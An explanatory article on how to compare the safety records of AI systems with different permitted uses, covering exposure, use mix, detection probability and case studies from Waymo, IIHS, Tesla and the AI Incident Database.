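# Comparing the safety records of AI systems with different permitted uses

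## What is being compared, and which question the comparison answers

The safety record of an AI system is the list of harmful events and near misses that its use has led to, usually set against the amount of that use. Regulators, insurers and buyers consult such records to judge which of two systems is safer. But systems differ in what their operators let them do. A driverless taxi service operates in a handful of cities, while a driver-assistance feature in a private car can be used almost anywhere the owner drives. One chatbot answers questions about a shop's catalogue, while another takes almost any question from almost anybody. These differences affect the incident totals, as does the quality of the systems, so a reader who compares the totals directly can easily rank the safer system lower.

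Take two invented products. A power company gives its customers a billing assistant, a chatbot that answers questions about bills and refuses everything else. Another firm sells a general assistant, which answers questions about bills and also medical questions. (A real one would do far more, but two kinds of question are enough for the arithmetic.) After a year the public record holds 10 incidents for the billing assistant and 140 for the general assistant. The figures behind those totals are invented too:

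| | Billing assistant | General assistant, bills | General assistant, medical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 1 million | 8 million | 2 million |
| Incidents per million conversations | 20 | 10 | 200 |
| Chance that an incident enters the record | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Incidents that occurred | 20 | 80 | 400 |
| Incidents on record | 10 | 40 | 100 |

On a question about a bill, the general assistant is half as likely as the billing assistant to cause an incident. Its total is larger because people use it ten times as much and because they bring it medical questions, which the billing assistant never takes. Someone who sees only the two totals will therefore think the general assistant is much more dangerous.

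### The terms and the formula

An *incident* is an event of harm or near harm that meets a stated definition. In the example, it is a wrong answer that harms a user who acts on it. The definition has to come first because people use the word for very different things. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a blueprint for insuring AI agents, pools actual harms, thwarted misuse and lawsuits in one incident index, and calls the result a very noisy signal.

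*Exposure* is the amount of use in which an incident could have occurred, such as miles, conversations or actions. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the opportunity for harm to occur. The *incident rate* is incidents divided by exposure. A *stratum* is a group of uses with similar risk, here bills or medicine. The *mix of use* is the share of a system's exposure in each stratum. The general assistant's mix is 80% bills and 20% medicine.

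These quantities fit together in one formula:

**expected recorded incidents = E × Σ w_s × h_s × r_s**

- E is the total exposure: 1 million conversations for the billing assistant, 10 million for the general one.
- The small s stands for a stratum, and Σ means that the products for all the strata are to be added up.
- w_s is the share of exposure in stratum s. For the general assistant w is 0.8 for bills and 0.2 for medicine, and the shares always add up to 1.
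- h_s is the incident rate in that stratum, for instance 200 per million medical conversations.
- r_s is the detection probability, the chance that an incident which occurs is noticed and enters the record. At 0.25, three medical incidents in four leave no trace.

With exposure in millions, the general assistant's total is 10 × (0.8 × 10 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 200 × 0.25) = 10 × (4 + 10) = 140. The billing assistant has a single stratum, so its total is 1 × (1 × 20 × 0.5) = 10. These are expected totals, and the count in any one year will vary around them because incidents are partly luck. The formula also assumes that somebody has already removed duplicates and false reports from the record.

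Mengesha and colleagues make nearly the same separation. They argue that raw counts combine the propensity to report, the scale of use and the frequency of harm per unit of use. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) names the same three factors, though the two groups share several members. The strata add a fourth factor, the mix of use, which cannot be left out when two products are used for different work.

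Each term can change a real count substantially. American crash reporting illustrates this for exposure (E). Since 2021 the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, has required companies to report certain crashes of vehicles with automated driving. Espeland (2026), of NHTSA, analysed 1,493 such crashes from July 2021 to June 2025 and expressly made no safety claim from them. The data could hardly support one because E is missing. According to NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* page, companies need not report how many vehicles they run or how far those vehicles travel. California does collect the mileage of autonomous test vehicles. Using it, Abraham and colleagues found that news-reported incidents stayed flat between December 2020 and November 2024 while incidents per million miles trended down, though the decline was not statistically distinguishable from no change (p = 0.27).

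The mix of use matters as much. Waymo, the driverless taxi company, publishes its crash record on its *Safety Impact* page, along with comparison rates for human drivers of 1.95 injury crashes per million miles in Phoenix and 6.71 in San Francisco. A fleet of such human drivers that did 90% of its miles in Phoenix and the rest in San Francisco would have a rate of 2.4 per million. A fleet with the reverse split would have a rate of 6.2, even though the two fleets drive equally well in each city. A difference in mix can even reverse a ranking that holds within every category, an effect known as Simpson's paradox.

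On detection, Abraham and colleagues compared the AI Incident Database, which volunteers and editors build largely from news reports, with the collision reports that California requires. Between January 2019 and February 2025, the database recorded 0 to 4 self-driving incidents a month and the state recorded 0 to 22, with a correlation of only 0.12 between the two monthly counts. Part of the mismatch arises because the database also includes crashes outside California and crashes of Teslas under human supervision. Even so, the database's count for a month was almost useless for estimating that month's collisions.

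### Describing a scope

The *scope of permitted use* is the set of tasks, users and settings that a system's operator allows. It largely determines which strata appear in the formula, so a comparison should start with a written description of each system's scope.

Car engineers have the best-developed vocabulary for this. The standard reference, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), from the engineering society SAE International, sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (full). Levels 2 and 4 matter most for safety records. At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, but a human driver must constantly watch the road. At Level 4, the system does all the driving and handles its own failures with no human standing by, but only within its *operational design domain*, the roads, places, weather and speeds for which its engineers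 built it. A Level 5 system would have no such limit, as *A revised framework for the assessment of psychological safety in autonomous vehicles* (2026) explains. SAE's definition of the domain, reprinted in *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026), also includes time of day and the presence or absence of particular traffic or road features.

The automation level describes the feature in use at a given moment, not the car. One trip can include both manual and Level 2 miles, so an analyst has to count them separately.

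Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, proposed carrying the idea over to AI in general. General-purpose models have no defined operating envelope, Khlaaf argued, and this makes their risk intractable to evaluate, because the number of possible applications is too large. Aviation authorities certify a particular aircraft design and never "vehicles" as such. Khlaaf's list of things to specify runs from the application and the users to the interfaces through which harm can enter, the protected characteristics of the people affected and the assets at stake. For comparing incident records a shorter list will usually do, provided that it gives separate lines to what the system can do by itself and to who is watching:

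| Part of the scope | Waymo's driverless taxis (Level 4) | A typical Level 2 feature | Billing assistant (invented) | General assistant (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | All of the driving on a passenger's trip | Steering and speed | Questions about bills | Questions about bills and health |
| Users | Ride-hailing customers | The car's owner and family | The company's customers | Any adult |
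| Setting | Five metropolitan areas with little snow | Wherever the maker lets the feature engage | One website | Web, phone apps, other firms' software |
| Tools and autonomy | Full control of the car | Partial control of the car | Reads the account, cannot change it | Searches the web |
| Human supervision | No driver | A driver who must watch constantly | None during the chat | The user |

Many current products differ in the tools they are permitted to use. Some are agents, which take actions through software as well as answering. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) distinguishes general-purpose agents, such as the coding tool Claude Code with its access to files, the command line and the internet, from domain-specific agents, which have a fixed range of tasks and only the tools those tasks need. According to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), narrowing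 an agent's range makes it less general but easier to control and less able to do harm. One of its examples is a retailer's assistant that helps customers choose from the catalogue. Permitted users can also differ, even between products from the same company. OpenAI's *Using ChatGPT agent in line with our policies* (2025) sets a minimum age of 18 for the agent, in addition to the usage policies that cover all of the company's services.

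Supervision and ownership also affect how much of the harm is recorded. NHTSA requires a report on a Level 2 crash only if someone died or went to hospital, an air bag opened, or a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user was struck. For the more automated Levels 3 to 5, certain property damage is enough. Most Level 2 cars are also privately owned, and a manufacturer may never hear of a crash unless the owner reports it. A restricted, closely watched product can therefore show more incidents than a loosely watched one simply because more of its harm is recorded (its r_s is higher).

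### Permitted, enforced and actual use

A written scope describes what the operator allows. What the software prevents is a separate matter, and so is what people do.

With a driverless taxi, the permitted use, the use the software allows and the actual use are nearly the same. The operator decides where the car may go, the software can block a trip beyond that area, and the passenger cannot meaningfully take over the steering. At Level 2 they can differ, because the driver is supposed to watch the road but can look at a phone instead. SAE defines the levels by the role the driver is expected to play, not by how well the driver performs it, so someone who neglects the road while using adaptive cruise control (a Level 1 feature) still counts as the driver. A mile of inattentive Level 2 driving therefore counts as a Level 2 mile in the statistics. NHTSA's crash form includes a question about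 whether the vehicle was inside its operational design domain, but companies may request confidentiality for the answer, so outsiders cannot always separate crashes within the permitted scope from crashes beyond it.

A chatbot's usage policy sets a looser boundary. Under Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, nobody may use the company's models to write malware or design weapons, and anyone who uses them to produce a diagnosis, for example, must have a qualified person review it before it reaches the patient. The review rule applies after the model has answered, so a developer who skips the review has left the permitted scope even though the model may have produced the same text as it would for a hospital that complies.

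The technical limits differ from the written ones. Anthropic runs real-time safeguards that block some outputs, and notes that being blocked does not by itself indicate a violation. The enforced scope is therefore narrower than the permitted one in some places, and wider in others, where the company relies on monitoring and on suspending accounts afterwards. Security researchers and life scientists can apply for access with adjusted safeguards, so two customers of the same model may be using products with different scopes.

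Actual use also differs from what product descriptions suggest. Mengesha and colleagues cite a December 2025 survey in which 32% of US adults had used AI chatbots for health information. About 72% of those had used ChatGPT, and only 15% had used a product from a healthcare provider. An analyst who stratified systems by product description would look for medical incidents mainly in medical products and would miss most of the exposure.

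The w_s in the formula should always come from actual use. If 3% of the billing assistant's users got it to give medical advice, medicine would be a stratum with w = 0.03, regardless of the power company's terms. Whether to count incidents from that use against the product depends on which question the comparison is meant to answer.

### Three questions

*When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) observes that evaluators of deployed AI often start with whatever data they have. It recommends starting with the claim and setting out how the evidence supports it in an "evaluation contract". "Which system is safer?" is not yet a claim anyone can check, because it covers at least three questions, which can have different answers, as the invented assistants show.

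| Question | What is held fixed | What is compared | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which system is safer at the same task? | The mix w_s, equal for both; exposure, by using rates | h_s | General: 10 against 20 per million conversations about bills |
| Is the restricted product, restriction included, safer? | Exposure only, by using rates | Σ w_s × h_s, each product with its own mix | Billing: 20 against 48 per million conversations |
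| Which causes more harm in total? | Nothing | E × Σ w_s × h_s | General: 480 incidents against 20 |

Detection is missing from the comparison column because r_s describes the record, not the harm. In all three cases the analyst has to correct for detection, or at least make it equal for both systems.

Comparing safety records on the same task helps show which system is better built for a given job. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) matches the human figures to the vehicle types, road types and locations of Waymo's driverless trips. Waymo's own page takes the same approach, weighting the human rate by where its cars drive and raising the injury figure to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that are never reported to the police. Over 271.3 million driverless miles to June 2026, its cars had 0.67 injury crashes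 per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers. Waymo did this analysis itself, but others can download and check the crash reports it used.

That is a large difference, and it comes from comparing Waymo's cars with all local drivers in particular places, including drunk and distracted drivers. Waymo accordingly describes the result as the effect of its driving on the status quo. Nobody has the mileage figures to show whether its cars are safer than a sober, attentive driver, and the data don't cover heavy snow. The same-task question can be answered only where there is *overlap*, meaning that both systems have exposure in the same strata. The invented record, for example, contains nothing on how the billing assistant would handle a medical question.

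When the comparison is between products with their restrictions in place, refusals count as part of the design. The power company is choosing what to put on its website, so it can reasonably count a refusal as a safety measure. The objection that the billing assistant has a better record because it declines the hard work is sound if the underlying model is being judged, but it matters less for the company's choice.

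But the figure of 48 per million may not apply to the company's customers. It comes from the general assistant's present users, a fifth of whose conversations are medical, while people who visit a power company's website mostly want to ask about their bill. Suppose the company installed the general assistant and the rates for each kind of question stayed the same. If 2% of conversations were medical, the overall rate would be 0.98 × 10 + 0.02 × 200 = 13.8 per million, which is lower than the billing assistant's 20. The two products would have equal rates if about 5% of conversations were medical. So we also need to specify whether each product keeps its present users or both serve the same people. It may also matter where customers take the questions that are refused, because if they use a worse chatbot, the restriction has moved some of the harm elsewhere.

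**Total harm.** A health ministry or a regulator with limited staff may care most about how many people get hurt, in which case the comparison should include exposure. Mengesha and colleagues give a real example, comparing two years rather than two products. They estimated how often a chatbot encouraged suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them, in conversations with US users seeking help over them. This happened in an estimated 2.4 million of 4 million such conversations in 2024 and 4 million of 12 million in 2025. The rate fell from 60% to about 33%, while the total rose by a factor of 1.7.

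These numbers are rough because they are extrapolated from OpenAI's published figures on ChatGPT to every other chatbot. When the researchers simulated the uncertainty, 59% of the weight went to the rate falling while use grew, 10% to both rising, and the rest to no clear classification. If the estimates are about right, a person in distress was safer with a chatbot in 2025 than a year earlier, but more people received a bad answer. Mengesha and colleagues add that a full analysis would use net harm, subtracting any harm the chatbots prevented by displacing other causes. Net harm matters for driverless cars too. A growing fleet will have more crashes every year, but if its trips replace human driving and it crashes at the rates Waymo reports, there will be fewer crashes overall.

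## Counting the same incidents for each system

A comparison has to count each system's incidents by the same rules, but the available records are seldom compiled that way. Companies file crash reports because a regulator requires them, drivers call the police when the damage looks expensive, and newspapers print what their readers will find interesting. If the counts cover different kinds of event, dividing each by the right exposure does not make them comparable.

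So the analyst has to recount both records, in roughly this order:

1. Write down one definition of an incident, including how severe it has to be.
2. Take the same period for both systems, using the date of the incident and not the date of the report.
3. Fix a rule for when an incident belongs to the system, for instance if a human took over just before it.
4. Merge reports of the same incident, and count the same unit on both sides.
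5. Estimate each record's detection probability and divide the count by it, or keep only the kinds of incident that both records catch.
6. Recount, then change any doubtful rule and see whether the answer survives.

In step 5, dividing the invented billing assistant's 10 recorded incidents by the detection probability of 0.5 gives 20 actual incidents. Nobody knows this probability so precisely for real systems, and most of the work goes into the other steps.

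### The federal crash reports

American studies of driverless cars often start from the crash reports that NHTSA has required since 2021. The agency wanted early warning of defects. According to a letter from Senator Markey's office (2026), it has said that it did not design the programme for like-for-like comparisons.

NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) sets out the current rules and defines a crash as any physical impact that causes, or allegedly causes, damage, injury or death. A company must consider reporting a crash if the automation was on at any time in the 30 seconds beforehand. For driverless cars, even a scratch could at first meet the damage threshold. On 16 June 2025 NHTSA raised the threshold to $1,000 of expected damage, with exceptions such as crashes in which the automated car was the only vehicle. It also stopped treating a tow-away as a reason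 to report a crash for Level 2 cars, and it now generally wants one report per crash even if several companies are involved.

These changes reduce the number of reports even if the cars drive as before. Anyone plotting a series that spans June 2025 should therefore apply the new threshold to the older months too, as far as the descriptions allow.

Human drivers generally have to report a crash to the police only if it injures somebody or does more than a set amount of damage, and many don't report even those crashes. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), around half of all crashes go unreported.

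### From 1,692 reports to 64 crashes

IIHS is the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body that American car insurers fund. In July 2026 three researchers published a study there that tried to make the two sides comparable. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, took the federal reports on Level 4 vehicles from July 2021 to December 2024 and cut them down in stages:

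| Stage | Number left |
|---|---|
| Reports filed | 1,692 |
| Separate incidents, after merging duplicates | 977 |
| Crashes on public roads with the automation engaged | 736 |
| Crashes that a person would, or might, have reported to the police | 159 |
| Of those, crashes of Waymo cars with no human driver | 64 |

Many duplicates were updates to an earlier report. Others came from two firms reporting the same crash, as when Cruise, a rival driverless-taxi company, and its owner, General Motors, both filed. The next cut removed 239 incidents, some for more than one reason. Of these, 88 happened away from public roads, 107 happened without the automation engaged, and 76 were not really crashes, including one in which a car scraped its underside while turning into a parking lot. Two more reports had too little text to judge.

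Most of the remaining 736 crashes were minor, and in 429 of them the automated car was stationary. The researchers read the narratives and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported the incident to the police, ignoring the car's expensive sensors and company name. An airbag deployment always made a crash reportable, but a complaint of pain from somebody who then left the scene usually did not. Two of the three researchers had to agree, and all three discussed the cases where no two did. They answered yes for 80 crashes and maybe for 79, together 22% of the total. The share was 7% for reversing crashes and 83% for the six head-on crashes.

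Waymo is the only one of the companies that publishes its driverless mileage in enough detail to calculate a crash rate. Its 64 crashes over about 50 million miles come to 1.28 per million, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same urban areas and years, excluding motorways. That is 68% lower (95% confidence interval 60% to 75%). By city, Waymo's rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco and 71% lower in Los Angeles. In Austin it was 4% higher, but that is based on two crashes, and with one fewer the rate would have been 48% lower than that of human drivers.

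The Phoenix figure may be a little generous. Arizona's police-reporting threshold is $300 of damage, compared with $1,000 in California and Texas, so the Phoenix benchmark includes more minor human crashes. The researchers tested the effect of this difference but did not adjust for it.

How much does the 68% depend on the reading of the narratives? The paper's tables contain enough detail for a recount under other rules:

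| Driverless Waymo crashes counted | Number | Per million miles | Compared with 4.06 for humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 372 in the sample | 372 | 7.4 | 83% higher |
| Reportable or maybe reportable | 64 | 1.28 | 68% lower |
| Reportable only | 25 | 0.50 | 88% lower |

The top row compares every crash that Waymo had to report, however minor, with only those human crashes that were reported to the police. This makes the cars look nearly twice as dangerous as human drivers. Teoh and colleagues designed the study to avoid this mistake and used the middle row, which counts all the doubtful cases against Waymo.

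Their judgements look consistent, though rough. They coded crashes as not reportable, maybe reportable or reportable, and the federal data recorded police involvement in 16%, 42% and 68% of these respectively. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) repeated the exercise by having a language model code the federal narratives under a written rubric. (ADS stands for automated driving system.) In a sample restricted to match the IIHS one, the model coded 26.8% of crashes as reportable or maybe reportable, compared with 21.6% in the original. If the same increase applied to Waymo's driverless crashes, its rate would be about 1.6 per million, still 61% below the human rate.

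In Jang's tests, the language model changed its answer about 18% of the time when the wording was altered in ways that should have made no difference. It also marked 18% of the crashes with an airbag deployment as not reportable, because the company's narrative never mentioned the airbag. But some automation will probably be necessary, since Teoh and colleagues themselves say that reading narratives by hand is unsustainable as fleets grow.

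### Airbags, tow trucks and injuries

A threshold based on a physical outcome, such as an airbag deployment, needs much less judgement. It works only if both sides of the comparison use the same outcome, and in Tesla's comparison they did not.

Tesla sells a Level 2 feature called Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD. In July 2025 its finance chief said that a car using FSD was ten times safer. Reuters examined the statistics in May 2026 and found that Tesla had counted only airbag-deployment crashes for its own cars, then compared them with a federal estimate of crashes in which a vehicle was towed. Tow trucks often collect cars whose airbags never deployed, so the figure for human drivers included many milder crashes. Marco Benedetti, a University of Michigan researcher and former NHTSA statistician, redid the calculation for Reuters using airbag crashes for both groups. The Teslas' advantage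 in miles between crashes fell from about ten times to about three. Two other researchers checked the result and agreed.

Tesla has since removed Autopilot, its older and simpler system, from the figures. It now claims that FSD is seven times safer, still using tow-away crashes for comparison. If the mismatch inflates the new number by the same factor of three, the like-for-like figure is a little over two. Benedetti does not consider even the factor of three a measure of safety, because Teslas are newer than the average car and their drivers choose when to use the feature.

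Tesla has published its reasons for using the tow-away data. It considered three federal sources. One samples all police-reported crashes, about 72% of which involved only property damage in 2023. Another covers only fatal crashes. Tesla chose the third, the Crash Investigation Sampling System, which samples police-reported crashes in which at least one passenger vehicle was towed. It judged these crashes the closest match in severity to the "major collisions" in its own record, and it liked that they are included whether or not anyone was hurt.

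That is a reasonable case for preferring this source to the other two, but it does not explain why Tesla used every crash in it. According to Reuters, the same source includes the airbag crashes that would have matched Tesla's own data. Tesla did not respond to Reuters's detailed questions.

Tesla also argues that the most direct comparison is between FSD and its own cars under manual control, because the same sensors record both. This is right as far as counting goes, and FSD's advantage is much smaller in this comparison. *New Tesla FSD safety data*, by Phil Koopman, an engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon University, calculates the difference from Tesla's November 2025 report. Cars using FSD went 8.9 million miles between major collisions, which is 5.9 times the national average of 1.5 million but 1.8 times the 5 million for manually driven Teslas with active safety features. Koopman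 does not accept the 1.8 either, because the roads and drivers may differ.

Even the same outcome can mean different things for two systems. Jang found 791 crashes in which only the automated car was towed and 159 in which the other party's vehicle was. Damage alone should not produce such a difference, because the automated car is usually the one hit, often while stationary. The likely explanation is that fleet operators tow any car that cannot resume driving by itself, for instance after a knock to a sensor, while a private owner would drive home. If any tow counts as severe, reversing crashes make up 10.3 times as large a share of severe driverless crashes as of severe human-driven ones. If only a tow of the other vehicle counts, there are no severe driverless reversing crashes.

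Counting only crashes that injure someone is also a problem, because an empty taxi has nobody inside to hurt. Of the 64 Waymo cars in the IIHS comparison, 31 were unoccupied. Waymo's rate of injury crashes was 81% below the human rate, partly because some of its cars were empty. In the crashes that Jang compared, somebody was hurt in 66% of the human drivers' crashes and 28% of the driverless cars' crashes. When the driverless car was occupied, the figure was 44%. By this estimate, empty cars account for about 42% of the gap between 66% and 28%.

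Whether to remove that advantage depends on the question. Having no occupants to injure does reduce total harm, at least if driverless taxis do not add traffic. But the absence of injuries in an empty car is little evidence of how well it drives. For comparing driving, a better threshold is whether an airbag deployed in any vehicle.

### Which crashes belong to the system

A driver who sees a hazard may take over at the last moment. Tesla counts a crash against FSD if the feature was on at any time in the five seconds before impact, while federal reporting uses 30 seconds. Koopman quotes Tesla as saying that five seconds covers the time a driver needs to recognise a hazard and take control, but replies that a surprised driver can need much longer.

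Suppose that FSD drifts towards the wrong lane, and the driver takes over and struggles for eight seconds before the car hits a barrier. If an airbag deploys, the manufacturer must report the crash to NHTSA, but Tesla's FSD statistics exclude it. The 30-second window, however, can wrongly include a crash that a driver causes alone 25 seconds after switching the feature off. Both windows are defensible, but rates based on different windows cannot be compared. Outsiders cannot redo Tesla's count with a 30-second window, because the company keeps the underlying crash data secret. Teoh and colleagues also considered why the human took over, and counted a crash as automated if a supervisor had switched the automation off to avoid an imminent collision.

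A comparison also needs a rule for crashes without contact. Under the federal order, a car that touches nothing still counts as involved in a crash if somebody alleges that its braking or steering contributed. Police records leave such cars out, so Waymo drops its no-contact crashes before comparing itself with police data. It also drops crashes in which its car was waiting in a legal parking space, because police data treat parked cars as fixed objects. These exclusions lower Waymo's count, but they are correct for that comparison. An estimate of all the harm its cars contribute to would have to include the no-contact crashes.

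Counting only the crashes that were the system's fault is misleading unless the benchmark also counts only at-fault crashes. Teoh and colleagues judged that Waymo's cars were, or may have been, the main contributor to 10 of the 64 driverless crashes. Comparing only those 10 with all human crashes would inflate the 68% reduction to 95%.

A seemingly neutral filter can also select almost only one company's crashes. When a car drives itself, Waymo enters "none" in the federal form's driver field, while Cruise entered a remote operator. Jang found that searching the 2021–2024 data for "none" returns 455 Waymo crashes and one from any other company, so a study that used this field to identify driverless cars would be almost entirely about Waymo.

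### Crashes and crashed vehicles

Official summaries usually give the number of crashes, while a company's record gives the number of times one of its vehicles was in a crash. These are different units, because most crashes involve more than one vehicle.

Waymo illustrates the problem with an example in which two human-driven cars each travel 100 miles and then hit each other. That is one crash in 200 miles, or 0.5 per 100 miles, although each driver has had one crash in 100 miles. If a driverless car travels 100 miles and collides with a car from outside its fleet, its operator records one crash in 100 miles, the same rate as each human driver. An analyst who compares that rate with the 0.5 will wrongly conclude that the driverless car crashes twice as often.

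The error is almost as large nationally. In 2022, American police recorded 5.93 million crashes involving 10.53 million vehicles, over 3.2 trillion miles. That makes 1.9 crashes per million miles, but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A driverless fleet with an average human record would look nearly 80% worse than average if an analyst used the first figure as its benchmark. The IIHS study avoids this by counting vehicle involvements on both sides. The same choice comes up outside driving whenever one incident can involve several systems. If two firms' AI agents mishandle a trade with each other, the analyst has to decide whether to count one incident or two.

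### Crashes that nobody reported

Even when the two records use the same definitions, one may omit more incidents than the other. A driverless car's sensors register collisions, and its operator risks penalties for failing to report them. Human drivers often settle collisions between themselves without reporting them.

Waymo corrects for unreported human injury crashes using NHTSA's estimate that 32% go unreported. The detection probability r is therefore 0.68, and dividing the police count by r makes it 1.47 times as high. Adding 32% to the count is a common mistake that corrects too little. Waymo's human benchmark of 3.77 injury crashes per million miles includes this correction. Without it, the benchmark would be about 2.56, and Waymo's advantage would still be 74%, compared with the 82% on Waymo's page.

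The 32% is a national estimate with no confidence interval, and Waymo acknowledges that the true share may vary from place to place. The company makes no correction for airbag deployments or serious injuries, because it has no estimate for airbag crashes. If human drivers leave some of these crashes unreported, the comparison is slightly unfair to Waymo.

Counts of minor crashes are much harder to correct for underreporting. Waymo's page gives the share of property-damage crashes that go unreported as 60% in one place and 69.7% in another, citing the same federal study both times. The police count would have to be multiplied by 2.5 under the first figure and by 3.3 under the second. An analyst who wants a result that holds despite this uncertainty should count crashes with injuries or airbag deployments instead.

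The IIHS study instead left the human count unchanged and removed the Waymo crashes that a person would not have reported. An analyst should use only one of these methods, because applying the 32% correction on top of the IIHS filter would correct for the same unreported crashes twice. The injury crash rates are very different, at 0.28 for Waymo and 1.49 for humans in the IIHS study and 0.67 and 3.77 on Waymo's page, but the reductions are 81% and 82%. The close match is partly luck, because the periods and places differ, but it illustrates that a stricter or looser count need not change the ratio much if it affects the Waymo and human counts alike.

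NHTSA warns that crash detection can differ between two automated systems partly because their cars transmit different amounts of data. Transmission can also fail in the most severe crashes. Koopman knows of several fatal crashes in which Tesla said it had received no data because the car was too badly damaged. If that happens often, r is lowest for the most severe crashes, and a single correction factor for all severities will be wrong.

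### What news-based databases leave out

Chatbots, deepfakes and most other AI products have no equivalent of the federal crash reports. Researchers often use public collections of incidents instead, mainly the AI Incident Database. It accepts reports of any alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system is implicated.

*Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024), written by the database's editors, describes how hard it is to count each incident exactly once. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, for example, families were wrongly accused of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. That could be one incident or one for every family, and nobody can say exactly when it began or ended. A popular chatbot can make the same mistake with thousands of users. News reports may also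 group several car crashes together without the details needed to separate them. The editors have proposed filing repeats as "variants" of a known incident, which makes the database easier to use but means that the number of entries doesn't equal the number of harmful events.

Abraham and colleagues tested how much can be learned from such a record alone. They compared the database with California's mandatory collision reports and found almost no correlation between the monthly counts. They also sorted each of 85 months into one of six phases, from "no evidenced occurrence" through "rapid expansion" to "rare and mitigated". They did this once using the database and once using the state's reports, then checked how often the two classifications matched.

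The phases matched in 15.3% of months. Some matches would happen by luck, and given how often each phase came up in each record, the expected share was 9.7%. *Cohen's kappa* measures how far agreement exceeds luck, as a fraction of the most it could exceed it:

**kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)**

Kappa here is (0.153 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097) = 0.062. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance, so the database was nearly useless for working out which phase California's collisions were in.

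A low score was likely because the database had no self-driving incident in 46 of the 85 months. Those months were classed as "no evidenced occurrence", a phase that no month had in the state's reports. The two records could therefore agree in at most 39 of the 85 months, or 46%, which caps kappa at about 0.40. The actual result was far below that cap, as the records matched in only 13 of those 39 months.

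Slow reporting explains little of this. The self-driving incidents took 170 days on average to be reported, so the latest months in the database are always incomplete, and a recently launched product's record will look better than it is. But shifting one series against the other by up to six months never raised the correlation above 0.2. Most of the collisions that companies had to report to California never became news.

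## Choosing the measure of exposure

Once both records cover the same kinds of incidents, the analyst has to divide each total by an amount of use. For cars, the usual measure is miles driven. For chatbots and agents, it could be anything from the number of users to the number of individual actions. Two honest analysts with the same incident counts can rank the same products in opposite orders if they choose different measures.

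Each unit of exposure should be an opportunity for the incident in question, and the analyst should be able to count these units the same way for both systems.

What counts as an opportunity depends on the type of incident. A driverless taxi can hit a pedestrian on any mile, but it can injure a passenger only on a mile with a passenger on board. The exposure for passenger injuries should therefore exclude empty miles, which still count for pedestrian injuries. Mengesha and colleagues recommend writing out a question that names who is at risk, what exposes them, which events count and over what period. Their study of chatbots and self-harm counted only conversations in which users sought help with that problem. They estimated the number from OpenAI's figure that about 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Dividing by all conversations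 would have produced a tiny rate, which would have fallen further whenever people used the chatbots more for unrelated tasks, such as finding recipes, even if the answers to people in distress stayed the same.

Consistent counting also means taking incidents and exposure from the same place and period. Abraham and colleagues divided 39 news-reported self-driving incidents by 23.4 million autonomous miles and got 1.67 incidents per million miles. But all the miles were driven in California and some of the incidents happened elsewhere, so the figure is higher than California's rate of news-reported incidents.

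It also helps if an operator cannot add units of exposure without adding opportunities for incidents. For example, an agent that reads a file in ten pieces performs ten actions instead of one, so its incident rate per action falls even though the agent is no safer.

No unit is right for every purpose:

| Unit | Question it suits | Favours | Hides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miles | How often does the car crash for the distance it covers? | Cars that make long motorway trips | Type of road, time spent in queues |
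| Hours | How often does something go wrong while the system is running? | Slow or often idle systems | How much gets done in an hour |
| Trips | How risky is one journey? | Services with short trips | Length of the trip |
| Users | How many incidents should a company expect per account? | Products that people seldom use | How much each person uses the product |
| Conversations | How risky is one enquiry? | Products with short conversations | Length and stakes of the conversation |
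| Messages | How reliable is each reply? | Chatbots that need many replies to settle a question | Whether anyone acts on the reply |
| Completed tasks | How risky is it to get a job done this way? | Systems with easy jobs | Jobs that failed or that the user abandoned |
| Agent actions | How reliable is each step? | Agents that work in many small steps | What a step can damage |

### A ranking that reverses

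The choice of measure can decide the result, as another invented example shows. An agent and a chatbot have the following records for one year, where a session is one conversation with the chatbot or one sitting of work with the agent.

| | Agent | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 100,000 | 1 million |
| Sessions | 1 million | 20 million |
| Actions (agent) or messages (chatbot) | 50 million | 100 million |
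| Incidents | 100 | 400 |
| Incidents per million users | 1,000 | 400 |
| Incidents per million sessions | 100 | 20 |
| Incidents per million actions or messages | 2 | 4 |

The agent is 2.5 times as bad as the chatbot per user and five times as bad per session, but only half as bad per action or message. The incidents are the same throughout. What differs is how much use each user and each session contains. An average agent session has 50 actions, while an average chatbot session has five messages. The *rate ratio*, which is one system's incident rate divided by the other's, changes accordingly:

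**rate ratio per session = rate ratio per action or message × (actions per agent session / messages per chatbot session) = 0.5 × (50 / 5) = 5**

The same step converts the ratio per session into a ratio per user. The agent's users average 10 sessions a year and the chatbot's average 20, so the ratio per user is 5 × (10 / 20) = 2.5. An analyst who knows these averages can convert any published rate into the others. Companies often publish only a rate per user for one product and a rate per message for another, and an analyst cannot compare these without the averages.

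An employer who wants to give accounts to 1,000 staff should look at the rate per user. If the staff use the products as existing customers do, the employer can expect about one incident a year with the agent and 0.4 with the chatbot. An engineer who wants to know how often a single step goes wrong needs the rate per action.

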